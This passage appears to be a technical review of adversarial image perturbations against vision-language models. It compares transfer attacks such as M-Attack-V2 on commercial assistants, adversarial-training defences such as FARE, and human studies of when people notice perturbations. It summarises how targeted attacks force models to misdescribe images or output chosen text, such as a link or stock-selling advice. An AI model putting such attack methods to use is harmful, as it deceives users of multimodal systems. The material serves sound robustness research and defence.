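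Using several surrogates at once is the second change. Suppose each network's gradient is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part of its own, r times as long, and that the networks' own parts are unrelated. Averaging the gradients of m surrogates keeps the shared part and shrinks the rest, so the cosine with the attacked model's gradient becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1 + r^2/m)(1 + r^2)}}.$$

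For r = 2, this is 0.20 with one surrogate, 0.32 with four and 0.45 with an unlimited number, so the attacker would need 5, 3.2 and 2.2 times the white-box bound, respectively. Adding surrogates never reduces the required bound to the white-box bound, because the attacked model also has directions that the attacker cannot learn from any surrogate.

The formula assumes that the surrogates differ in unrelated ways, but similar encoders share quirks. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, found that the choice of surrogates can matter as much as their number. One pair of encoders reached 70% success on Claude 3.7 and 59% on Gemini 2.5, while another pair reached 6% and 92%. A group of four that cut images into patches of different sizes did well on both, with 67% and 97%.

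The third change is to match local regions instead of whole images. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduces M-Attack, which takes random crops of the source and the target at every step and moves their representations closer together. A perturbation that has to work for many crops can't depend on the exact position of each pixel. This helps it transfer to another model, which may resize the image and cut it into patches differently.

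Cropping has a drawback, which Zhao and colleagues traced to the patch grid of the surrogates. When the crop shifts by a few pixels, every patch contains a slightly different set of pixels, and the gradient changes almost completely. Two crops had gradients with a cosine similarity below 0.1 once their overlap fell below 80% of their combined area. Successive steps in M-Attack therefore push in nearly unrelated directions. Their own version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of several crops before each step. If σ² is the variance of a single crop's gradient and ρ̄ the average correlation between the crops' deviations from their mean, they show that averaging K crops leaves a variance of at most

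$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

With ten crops, 10% of the variance remains if there is no correlation and 19% if the correlation is 0.1. At that correlation, adding crops can never bring the bound below 10%.

M-Attack crops the target drastically, which can cut out the object the attacker wants. M-Attack-V2 also replaces this cropping with milder changes and a few extra photographs that resemble the target. A surrogate may represent one photograph oddly, but it's less likely to represent several similar ones in the same odd way. When Zhao and colleagues removed both the averaging over crops and the extra photographs, success fell from 68% to 49% on GPT-6 Astra and from 58% to 32% on GPT-6 Luna.

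### Success on commercial models

In its best-known results, M-Attack-V2 reached 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 40%, 40% and 85% for M-Attack. All of these are targeted results at 16/255, from 100 pairs of source and target images.

The success criterion is lenient because the judge's similarity score only has to exceed 0.3, whereas several other papers require 0.5. Under the strictest keyword test, which requires every keyword, the attack succeeded 16% of the time on GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge, so it scored its own descriptions.

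With 100 pairs, sampling error alone is about ±10 percentage points for a rate near 60%. Zhao and colleagues repeated the test with 1,000 pairs and got 53% on GPT-6 Astra and 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol, which are probably better estimates. They didn't include Claude in the larger test.

They also ran both attacks at smaller bounds, again without Claude and with 100 pairs. The results at 16/255 come from a separate run, which is why the figure for GPT-6 Astra is 68% here.

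| Model | M-Attack-V2, 4/255 | M-Attack-V2, 8/255 | M-Attack-V2, 16/255 | M-Attack, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 13% | 44% | 68% | 40% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19% | 49% | 58% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 20% | 69% | 94% | 88% |
| Grok 4.7 | 57% | 98% | 100% | 95% |

On the three GPT-6 models, the newer attack at 8/255 does at least as well as the older one at 16/255. Improving the method helped about as much as doubling the bound, which suggests that much of the older attack's perturbation must have consisted of changes that didn't transfer. The table also shows that 16/255 is partly a convention, because 8/255 is enough for nearly every pair on Grok 4.7, and 4/255 is enough for more than half.

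The attacks don't use the full 16/255 either. The average change per colour value was about 7.7 steps for M-Attack and 9.7 for M-Attack-V2. When successive iterations disagree about which direction to change a value, it moves back and forth and ends up well inside the bound. Using more of the allowed change doesn't guarantee success. SSA-CWA, an attack from 2023, changed each value by about 15 steps on average but succeeded on only 11% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra.

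The success rate at a given bound depends heavily on the model, and newer models aren't always harder to attack. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on all pairs against GPT-5 and on 60% against GPT-6 Astra, but its success rate rose from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. A different judge scored the older models, so small differences would mean little, but these are large. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the cause is a new encoder, different image processing or a deliberate defence.

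### The same attacks at 8/255 and 16/255

Wang and colleagues tested their attack, SGHA-Attack, on three older commercial models. The attack matches the altered image to several generated images of the target instead of one, at the surrogate's intermediate layers as well as its last. They used 100 pairs, each with an image and a target text, and measured the similarity between the altered image and the original in two ways. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, while PSNR, in decibels, is lower for larger changes.

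| Attack | Bound | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 | SSIM | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 8/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.90 | 34.3 |
| AttackVLM | 16/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.74 | 28.8 |
| M-Attack | 8/255 | 4% | 3% | 1% | 0.89 | 33.8 |
| M-Attack | 16/255 | 47% | 45% | 7% | 0.75 | 28.8 |
| SGHA-Attack | 8/255 | 20% | 8% | 3% | 0.89 | 33.7 |
| SGHA-Attack | 16/255 | 79% | 67% | 26% | 0.75 | 28.7 |

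These targeted success rates exaggerate the effect of the bound, because the attacks ran for 100 steps at 8/255 and 300 steps at 16/255. An attack still improving at step 100 would have gained from the extra steps even at the same bound.

At 16/255 the three attacks have almost the same similarity scores, but their success on GPT-4o ranges from 0% to 79%. The scores depend on the size of the change and hardly at all on whether the attack succeeds. Doubling the bound for SGHA-Attack did not quite double the perturbation. Its PSNR values correspond to a typical change of about 5.3 steps at the smaller bound and 9.3 at the larger one.

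Wang and colleagues found that at 8/255, SGHA-Attack made GPT-4o misdescribe the source image in 61% of cases but give the target description in only 20%. It was also much easier to make the classifiers of 2015 give a wrong answer than a chosen one.

When Zhao and colleagues reran SGHA-Attack on six newer commercial models at 16/255, it succeeded on 1% to 4% of pairs, while M-Attack succeeded on at least 24% on every model. Wang and colleagues had found the opposite order. The original generated images weren't available, so Zhao and colleagues used the target image instead, which may have weakened the attack. A lack of random crops may also explain the result. For commercial models, Wang and colleagues had built their method into M-Attack, which uses random crops, but the rerun seems to have used their loss on its own. If so, using several surrogates without local matching achieves very little.

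### Three costs in one bound

An attack on a commercial model needs enough budget to move the representation, to make up for what doesn't transfer, and to make up for what the service destroys when it resizes or compresses the image. If ε₀ is the bound that a white-box attack needs, c the share of the effect that transfers and s the share that survives processing, the linear estimate is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{\varepsilon_0}{c \cdot s}.$$

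In an example with invented numbers, an attack needs a bound of 4/255 with full access to the model. If it loses two thirds of its effect in transfer and then a quarter of the remainder in compression, it would need 16/255. The formula is only a guide to how these losses multiply, because matching a whole representation isn't a linear problem. Experiments on open models can measure each loss separately.

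**Moving the representation.** White-box attacks on losslessly saved images that the model doesn't resize, like those on Qwen3-VL, measure this cost by itself.

To isolate the effect of transfer on an attack's success, researchers have to test the same altered image on the surrogate and on another model. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) did this for image-text retrieval, where a model matches photographs with captions. These attacks are untargeted, since they succeed whenever the correct match drops out of the top results. An attack on the image alone, with a bound of 2/255, displaced the right caption from first place in 57.0% of cases on its surrogate, ALBEF, and in 3.7%, 8.3% and 10.0% on three other models.

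Their full attack also replaces one word of the caption. It succeeded in 94.8% of cases on ALBEF and 52.5% on a version of CLIP. Raising the image bound to 8/255 and 16/255 increased the success rate on CLIP to 63.3% and 72.2%. Even at 16/255, the transferred attack on CLIP did worse than the white-box attack on ALBEF at 2/255, an eighth of that bound. The image perturbation doesn't account for all of the 52.5%, because replacing a word without changing the photograph succeeded in 29.2% of cases.

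Zhao and colleagues optimised 1,000 targeted adversarial images on each of ten encoders and scored how well they worked on the other nine. The scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.61, and transfer was hardest between encoders with different patch sizes. They left out each encoder's score on its own images, so the results show which encoders resemble each other but not how much of the white-box effect is lost in transfer.

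Researchers can test whether an attack survives compression by giving one model the same altered image with and without processing. Wang and colleagues did this at 8/255 with JPEG compression at quality 75, and with a reduction from 256 brightness levels per colour to 16.

| Model | No processing | 16 levels | JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 89.4% | 81.7% | 77.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 94.7% | 73.9% | 27.4% |
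| LLaVA | 96.4% | 76.4% | 38.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 73.4% | 44.4% | 15.8% |

Most attacks survive the reduction to 16 levels, even though the levels are 17 steps apart and the perturbation moves no value by more than 8. A change of 8 steps pushes almost half of all values across the midpoint between two levels, and those values then change by the full 17. Rounding therefore makes the perturbation coarser without removing it on average. JPEG is more destructive because it discards fine detail, which makes up much of a perturbation.

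Having to transfer the attack from one model to another probably did little to lower the success rates without processing. The settings Wang and colleagues describe suggest that, for these open models, they chose surrogates that resembled the attacked model's own encoder. That would help explain why the same attack at the same bound succeeds 96.4% of the time on LLaVA and 20% of the time on GPT-4o.

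JPEG compression affects M-Attack-V2 much less. At 16/255, compression at the same quality changed its success rate from 99% to 97% on GPT-4o, from 67% to 68% on Claude 3.7 and from 97% to 82% on Gemini 2.5. This may be because the bound is larger, or because averaging over crops and encoders favours coarser patterns that JPEG preserves. Neither team compressed images from the same attack at both bounds, so we can't tell how much the larger bound helps the attack work after compression.

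DiffPure, a stronger treatment, does remove the perturbation by adding noise to the image and then having a generative model clean it up. It reduced M-Attack-V2's success rate to between 20% and 72% in its mild setting and to 8% or less in its strong setting. In the strong setting, however, the generative model redraws much of the picture.

Ren and colleagues found that JPEG compression changed the success of their retrieval attack by less than three percentage points, even at 2/255. But the attack also replaces a word in the caption, which compressing the photograph doesn't affect, so the result is weak evidence that such a small perturbation survives compression.

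None of these tests varies resizing alone. Outside researchers cannot separate even the first two effects on commercial models, because only the companies that hold the weights could run the white-box attack for comparison.

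## Does adversarial training force the attacker to make visible changes?

Adversarial training means training a network on perturbed images. A defender can use it even when the attacker can read the model's weights. If the trained network withstands every perturbation too small for people to notice, the attacker has to make larger ones, which people might see.

### Training on the worst perturbation

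Each training step contains an attack. For every image xᵢ with label yᵢ, an inner search looks for the perturbation within ε that raises the loss most. An outer update then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the perturbed image:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_i \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, y_i\big).$$

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with a few steps of projected gradient descent. The network therefore learns to resist the perturbations that a short search finds. This training doesn't guarantee robustness to better attacks, so researchers have to measure that afterwards.

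TeCoA (Mao and colleagues, 2023) applies adversarial training to CLIP's image encoder, with ImageNet's class names as labels. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two problems with this method in *Robust CLIP*. The loss only involves ImageNet's classes, so the encoder's output for anything else can change. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of the output vector, but the language model receives the vector at its full length.

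Their own method, FARE, needs no labels or text. If φ₀ is the original encoder and φ the copy in training, the loss for an image x is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi_0(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

A low loss means that φ gives nearly the same output for every perturbed version of x as φ₀ gives for x. The new encoder can then replace the old one without retraining the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues used 10 steps for the inner search and trained on ImageNet for two passes, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP.

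Such an encoder should also resist attempts to imitate another image. If no perturbation within ε moves the output further than r from φ₀(x), then by the triangle inequality

$$\big\|\varphi(x+\delta) - \varphi(x_t)\big\|_2 \;\ge\; \big\|\varphi_0(x) - \varphi(x_t)\big\|_2 - r.$$

Sabour and colleagues' attack on an ordinary classifier left only 12% of the original distance to the target. An attacker could match that here only if r were at least 88% of the original distance.

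### Which attacks still succeed

Several studies have put robust encoders into LLaVA and tried to force it to output a chosen sentence, such as a website link. They ran Auto-PGD, a projected gradient method that sets the step size automatically, for 5,000 or 10,000 steps. For each combination of encoder and perturbation bound, Schlarmann and colleagues made 150 attempts, *Robust-LLaVA* made 75, and *Double Visual Defense* made 60.

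| Study | Encoder and training bound | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | Ordinary CLIP | 100% | 100% | – | – |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | FARE, 2/255 | 0% | 2.0% | – | – |
| Schlarmann and colleagues | FARE, 4/255 | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | FARE, 4/255 | 0% | 0% | 12% | – |
| *Double Visual Defense* | FARE, 4/255 | – | 0% | 1.7% | 65.0% |
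| *Double Visual Defense* | TeCoA, 4/255 | – | 0% | 0% | 26.7% |
| *Double Visual Defense* | Its own model, up to 8/255 | – | 0% | 0% | 3.3% |

The attack failed in all 60 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as about 5%. Against ordinary CLIP it succeeded every time, and that difference is far too large to be due to chance.

Malik and colleagues ran the same kind of targeted attack in 2026 but report less resistance from FARE, describing attacks on it at 8/255 as largely successful. They ran 10,000 steps, as *Robust-LLaVA* did, but had retrained FARE on images 336 pixels wide instead of 224, which may explain part of the disagreement. FARE's resistance at 8/255, twice its training bound, remains uncertain.

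All these attackers computed gradients through the defended model. A perturbation made for the undefended model is a poor test of the defence. At 4/255, Schlarmann and colleagues' untargeted attack on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP cut its caption score from over 100 to 3.1, but LLaVA with FARE in place of CLIP scored 105.3 on the same images. The result also depends on the strength of the attack. Malik and colleagues' single run of Auto-PGD at 8/255 left FARE with an average caption score of 39.0, while a stronger sequence, which attacks the surviving images again at higher numerical precision, left it with 13.0.

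The attacks were adapted to the defended weights, but every targeted test still tried to make the model output a fixed sentence. None tried to make the encoder's output match its output for another photograph. Forcing an exact sentence is difficult, and an attacker who can't do it may still be able to change what the model recognizes in the image.

There is some evidence that attacks can still succeed within the bound used in training. On 13 image collections that FARE did not train on, the encoder trained at 4/255 classified 61.1% of unaltered images correctly on average, but only 32.4% under attack at 4/255. So an attacker could cause an error on nearly half the images that the encoder otherwise classified correctly. LLaVA's caption score on COCO likewise dropped from 102.4 to 40.9. These attacks only had to cause an error, and the results don't show how often an attacker could choose which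 error.

Malik and colleagues also measured how far an attack moves the visual features that LLaVA's language model receives. The cosine similarity between the original and altered images' features was 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their best model, which combines an encoder pretrained on perturbed images with a language model fine-tuned on such images. A similarity of 0.95 leaves little room to imitate an unrelated photograph. However, their attack targeted the model's text output rather than its features, so an attack aimed directly at the features might move them further.

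### The cost on unaltered images

Schlarmann and colleagues compared encoders on unattacked images. The caption score measures agreement with human-written captions. VQAv2 consists of questions about everyday photographs, and TextVQA of questions about text in the image.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions (COCO) | VQAv2 | TextVQA | Classification, 13 collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 74.5% | 37.1% | 73.1% |
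| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 71.7% | 31.9% | 67.0% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 68.3% | 27.6% | 61.1% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 63.2% | 20.7% | 54.2% |

Training at the larger bound reduces accuracy more, with the largest drop in reading text, perhaps because letters depend on fine detail. Some losses are much larger than the averages. On EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE at 4/255. LLaVA also became worse at telling whether an object was in the picture.

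Robust encoders also perform poorly on unusual images. *Robust-LLaVA* found that FARE's caption scores fell by more than half on photographs with added snow, frost, fog, blur or noise. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested robust and ordinary CLIP under natural variation in classification, segmentation and question answering, and the robust version did worse in most cases. A defender who expects unusual images more often than attacks might reasonably keep the ordinary encoder.

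Part of the performance loss comes from adding robustness after the encoder's original training, with a small dataset. *Double Visual Defense* instead trained an encoder from the start on perturbed versions of captioned web images. With that encoder, LLaVA answered 45.1% of TextVQA questions correctly, compared with 46.1% with ordinary CLIP at the same resolution and 27.1% with FARE. But the new encoder was also larger and had different training data, so the comparison overstates the method's benefit. Malik and colleagues tested a similarly trained encoder of the same size as CLIP. Its average caption score was 96.1, compared with 100.3 for CLIP and 87.6 for FARE.

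*Double Visual Defense* estimates that perturbing the images during training multiplies the computation by 5 to 10, and its encoder took about a week to train on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's AI chips. For its most robust version, the language model was also trained on images perturbed at 8/255. This version had only 3.3% targeted success at 16/255, but its TextVQA accuracy fell to 38.9%.

Starting from an ordinary encoder and training the combined model on perturbed images doesn't work. When Malik and colleagues did this, the average caption score on unaltered images fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the model still scored zero under their strongest attack. Keeping an ordinary encoder alongside a robust one doesn't work either, because an attacker only has to corrupt the weaker of the two. *Robust-LLaVA* tried this to recover accuracy, and with perturbations of up to 4/255 the COCO caption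 score dropped to 18.1, compared with 93.2 for the robust encoder alone.

Methods that need less compute have improved slowly since FARE. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reintroduces text to guide training, and *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) changes how the inner search makes adversarial images. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) reports an average caption score 1.8 points above FARE's and accuracy on questions 1.4 points higher, both under untargeted attacks at 8/255. These gains are small compared with those from training on perturbed images from the start.

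### Beyond the training bound

The best attack can only get stronger as the bound grows, but how much stronger can't be worked out from a result at 4/255.

Adversarial training within 4/255 of photographs does not limit how far a perturbation of 8/255 can move the representation. A perturbation δ of that size consists of two steps of 4/255 in the same direction. Training limits how far the first step moves the representation, because that step starts from a photograph x, but the second starts from x + δ/2, an image that is already perturbed. The two steps together can therefore move the representation more than twice as far as the limit for one step. Even a mathematical proof of robustness within 4/255 of every photograph would not limit the second step.

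The table of targeted attacks shows that protection can drop sharply when the perturbation limit doubles. In *Double Visual Defense*, FARE trained at 4/255 withstood almost every attack at 8/255 but failed 65% of the time at 16/255. TeCoA failed less often at 16/255, which *Double Visual Defense* attributes to its captions depending less on the image. Such a model is harder to control through the image, but it is also less useful.

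A targeted attack can make captions worse even when it fails to produce the attacker's chosen sentence. In *Robust-LLaVA*, FARE's caption score under targeted attack fell from 93.7 at 2/255 to 84.1 at 4/255 and 53.9 at 8/255, although the attack produced the chosen sentence in only 12% of cases even at 8/255.

### Perturbations that resemble the target

Adversarial training also changes what a successful perturbation looks like. A linear classifier with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, shows why. Suppose that pixel i, measured from its overall mean, averages +μᵢ in one class and −μᵢ in the other. If wᵢ is the pixel's weight, the classifier's average margin under the worst perturbation is

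$$\sum_i \big(w_i\mu_i - \varepsilon\,|w_i|\big).$$

Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε. If the two class averages differ by less than 2ε on a pixel, giving that pixel any weight reduces the worst-case margin, so training for a large worst-case margin removes the weight. The attacker can then gain only by changing the remaining pixels, and the most effective change moves them towards the other class's average. An ordinary classifier also uses thousands of pixels on which the averages differ only slightly, and an attack on those pixels looks like noise.

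Something similar happens in deep networks, though this is only an analogy because they combine pixels into features. The gradient of a robust network, displayed as an image, often shows shapes that people associate with the class. Researchers call these perceptually aligned gradients. In the terms of Ilyas and colleagues, adversarial training has removed the fragile features, so the attacker has to change features that people also use.

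In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether such perturbations change what people see. They altered photographs of animals using ordinary and robust versions of the same classifier. Raters on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

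When perturbations were made using a robust classifier, with a 2-norm limit of 30, people chose the target category 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the ordinary classifier did not make people more likely to choose the target, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category. When the aim was only to disrupt recognition, people failed to report the original category in about 90% of cases. Showing the images for longer, up to 800 milliseconds, made little difference.

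Gaziv and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment that was similar to the attacks on representations. They moved the image's features towards the average features of 60 photographs of a new animal category, without training a classifier for it. People again tended to report the target category, though less often than in the main experiment.

They describe a 2-norm of 30 as low because people's judgements are stable under random changes of that size. But it is large compared with the perturbations used in attacks on vision-language models. Their images have 150,528 colour values, so if these run from 0 to 1, as is usual, the typical change per value is about 20/255. Even a bound of 16/255 per value limits the 2-norm to 24.3 on such an image. The experiment therefore shows that robust models lead to changes that people respond to, but not that people would see the target at 4/255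 or 8/255.

The raters also weren't asked whether anyone had altered the image. Someone who briefly sees a picture of a dog altered to look like a cat may take it for an ordinary picture of a cat. The change is then visible but still deceives the person. The model is arguably no longer making a mistake, since it gives the same answer as the person.

For vision-language models, the evidence is researchers' own inspection of a handful of examples. *Double Visual Defense* shows images altered to make LLaVA advise people to sell their stocks. At the same perturbation bound, the artefacts were easier to see when the attacked model was robust. At 16/255, the images made to attack the paper's own models seemed to contain written fragments of the target sentence.

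A perturbation that resembles its target doesn't prove that the attacked model was robust. The bird-like shape in Poursaeed and colleagues' pattern came from an attack on an ordinary classifier. Their universal perturbation used the same pattern for every image, so it couldn't exploit the details of any one photograph. It had to outweigh whatever each photograph showed, and strong features of some class are a good way to do so.

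### How much the attacker has to give up

An attacker needs a perturbation of at most 2/255 to force an exact sentence from LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. Reliable success seems to take between 8/255 and 16/255 with FARE trained at 4/255, and even 16/255 is rarely enough with the most robust model in *Double Visual Defense*. Schlarmann and colleagues judged that a user who looks closely could notice a change of 4/255, so adversarial training probably makes many of these attacks visible. Both defences lower the caption score by 10 to 15%.

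The case that adversarial training forces visible changes is weaker for attacks that make a model mistake the subject of a photograph for something else. A robust encoder still makes many errors within its training bound, and the attacker may be able to control some of them. Running Zhang and colleagues' alignment attack on such an encoder, at bounds from 2/255 to 16/255, would show whether the attack can still make the encoder mistake a dog for a chosen cat before the cat becomes visible in the picture.

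## At what bound do people notice the perturbation?

People may notice a perturbation when they see the original photograph beside the altered one, but miss it when they see only the altered one. Researchers have tested visibility with at least four kinds of task, and the bound at which people notice the perturbation depends heavily on the task.

| Task | What people see | What they have to say |
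|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the original and the altered image side by side | whether the two differ |
| Detection | one image | whether someone has altered it |
| Recognition | one altered image | what it shows |
| Influence | one or two altered images | which category or image fits better |

Detection tests are closest to how people come across altered photographs online, usually without the original. Comparison tests matter for well-known pictures, because anyone can look up the original. Recognition is the easiest condition for an attacker to meet, since an altered photograph of a dog only has to remain recognisable as a dog. Influence tests check if a perturbation made for a network also shifts people's judgement, whether or not they notice it.

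### Side by side

*On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), a paper on attacking networks that locate people's limbs and joints, reports a test in which 36 people rated 31 pairs of images, with the original always on the left. A rating of 1 meant that they saw no difference, 2 that they saw one but it didn't bother them, and 3 that it was annoying. The mean rating was below 2 at bounds of 1/255 to 8/255 and above 2.5 at 16/255 and 32/255.

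The mean can be below 2 even if most people noticed a change. If 70% of the ratings were 2 and the rest were 1, for example, the mean would be 1.7. The change seems to become annoying between 8/255 and 16/255, but it may become visible at a much smaller bound. Every pair contained an altered image, so we don't know how often the same people would have reported a difference between two identical images.

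### Why a detection rate isn't enough

When people judge one image at a time, the detection rate, which psychologists call the hit rate, is the share of altered images that they call altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered images that they call altered. Someone who is inclined to call any image altered can have a high rate of both while noticing few of the perturbations.

Signal detection theory separates what people can see from how ready they are to say so. It assumes that every image gives an impression of noisiness, which varies from image to image. Altered images look noisier on average, and the viewer flags every image that exceeds some personal threshold. The sensitivity index d′ (read "d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations:

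$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. A viewer who lowers the threshold raises both H and F, and d′ stays the same. A viewer who can't tell the images apart has a d′ of 0 at any threshold.

Suppose two people each judge 100 altered and 100 unaltered photographs.

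| Viewer | Altered images flagged | Unaltered images flagged | Correct answers | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 80% | 70% | 55% | 0.32 |
| Cautious | 40% | 3% | 68.5% | 1.63 |

The suspicious viewer has twice the cautious viewer's hit rate but is barely better than chance at telling altered images from unaltered ones. The cautious viewer can see the perturbation much better and misses most altered images only because of a strict threshold for calling an image altered. If a paper reported only the hit rates, readers would draw the wrong conclusion about which viewer sees the perturbation better.

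### Birds with perturbations of 1 to 8 steps

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) tested whether people could detect perturbations at the small bounds that matter most for white-box attacks. They recruited 330 participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Participants first saw an unaltered photograph and one altered at 8/255, then a pair with a perturbation of 1/255, to warn them that the difference could be hard to see.

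Each person then judged 50 images, 224 pixels wide, made from 10 photographs of birds. Each photograph appeared unaltered and with perturbations bounded at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but they caught most of the altered images from 4/255 upwards and over 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too noticeable for an attack to count as truly successful, and that smaller perturbations are more dangerous where a person could check the images.

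Four fifths of the images were altered, so someone who flagged every image would have been right 80% of the time. To interpret the 80% hit rate, we therefore need the false-alarm rate, which the paper plots but doesn't discuss. Indirect evidence suggests that it was low. If people almost always missed a perturbation of 1/255, they rarely called those images altered, and they are unlikely to have flagged the unaltered versions much more often. With a false-alarm rate of 20%, for instance, d′ at 8/255 would be about 1.7.

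The perturbations people saw in this study came from attacks on two bird classifiers. Nobody saw representation-targeted perturbations, which may look different. If people notice both kinds equally well, the representation-targeted attack on Qwen3-VL starts to work well at about the bound where people start to notice the perturbation. At 4/255, that attack fully replaced the subject in 38.2% of photographs.

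### M-Attack-V2 at 8 and 16 steps

Zhao and colleagues tested a representation-targeted attack, their own M-Attack-V2. They showed people 50 images in random order, 25 of them altered, and asked them to label each one as perturbed or clean. They averaged the results over ten groups of participants. The d′ values and the last column below are calculated from their hit and false-alarm rates. The last column gives the share of correct answers expected from people with the same d′ and no bias toward either answer.

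| Bound | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Correct with a neutral threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 | 67% |
| 16/255 | 42% | 2% | 1.85 | 82% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered images pass the human check at 16/255, even when people are looking for perturbations. That figure is correct for the very strict threshold these people used. They hardly ever judged an unaltered photograph to be altered, so they missed many altered ones. The d′ of 1.85 means that the perturbation is fairly easy to see for anyone willing to accept more false alarms, such as a moderator who can send doubtful images for a second check.

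These d′ values are rough because they combine people with different thresholds, and because a false-alarm rate of 2% is based on very few answers. If the true rate were 4%, d′ at 16/255 would be 1.55. The attack would still be about twice as detectable at 16/255 as at 8/255, although the difference looks smaller from the hit rates alone.

In a second test, Zhao and colleagues compared four attacks at 16/255. They showed ten people 40 perturbed images, ten from each attack, but told them that exactly half were perturbed. The participants had to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

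| Attack | Share of its images picked |
|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 54% |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% |
| M-Attack | 30% |

These figures rank the attacks by how visible they are relative to each other, but they are not detection rates. Everyone had to pick half of the images, so the four figures would average 50% whether all four attacks were obvious or all four were invisible. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the share for M-Attack-V2, even if its images stayed the same. The test also had no unaltered images, so it has no false-alarm rate.

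### Altered faces

Even at some larger bounds, people often fail to tell whether an image has been altered. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) used an attack that needs only the model's outputs, and asked Mechanical Turk workers whether photographs of faces had been digitally altered, or whether they couldn't tell. Eleven workers judged each image, and their most common answer was correct for 47% of images at a bound of 10/255, 64% at 16/255 and 68% at 25/255.

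These percentages cover altered and unaltered faces together, so hits and false alarms can't be separated. Guessing wouldn't necessarily give 50%, since there were three possible answers. The slow rise from 16/255 to 25/255 may be because the average magnitude of the perturbation went up only from 5.4 to 6.6. A larger bound let the attack succeed sooner, without using all the change it was allowed.

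The workers had first seen an example of a face altered at 50/255. After seeing a perturbation that large, a person may mistake one of 10/255 for an ordinary blemish.

### Why the results differ at 8/255

At the same bound, people detected over 80% of the altered bird images and 27.4% of the M-Attack-V2 images. The two studies differ in too many ways to single out one cause for this gap, and only some of the possible causes have been tested.

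We can check for response bias with the published numbers. For the bird study to have the same d′ as the M-Attack-V2 study at 8/255, its participants would have had to flag about 48% of the unaltered birds. They almost always missed perturbations of 1/255, so they surely didn't flag that many unaltered birds. A lower threshold for flagging images may well explain part of the difference in hit rates, but the birds' perturbations were probably also easier to see.

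There is also evidence that the pattern of the perturbation affects whether people notice it. In the comparison of four attacks, all at the same bound, people picked 84% of the images from one attack and 30% from another. Part of this difference comes from the amount of change, since AnyAttack moved each colour value by about 14 steps on average and M-Attack by fewer than 8. But SSA-CWA changed the values slightly more than AnyAttack and people picked its images much less often, so the arrangement of the changes must matter too. M-Attack-V2 at 8/255 moved each value by 5.9 steps on average. If the attacks on the bird classifiers used more of the bound than that, as attacks that follow the sign of the gradient commonly do, their images would have contained more noise at the same ε.

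Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015), in *Foveation-Based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, had already found a large effect of this kind by looking through a few hundred altered images themselves. Perturbations from the gradient-sign method, which spread evenly over the image, became visible at about 15/255. Those from the older L-BFGS method, which concentrate on the object, became visible only when the largest change reached about 100/255. When Luo and colleagues measured the average change per pixel, the threshold was about 15 for both methods. They describe these thresholds as rough estimates that depend strongly on the image. Although they knew what to look for, they put the threshold well above the 4/255 at which most participants caught the altered birds, which is a good reason not to rely on researchers' own inspection.

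The other candidates are conjecture, since neither study varied them:

- **Examples shown beforehand.** The bird study showed what a perturbation of 8/255 looks like and then tested people at that bound. Zhao and colleagues describe no such examples.
- **Repeated photographs.** Every bird appeared five times. Someone who remembered a cleaner version could compare the two, which makes the task more like the side-by-side test.
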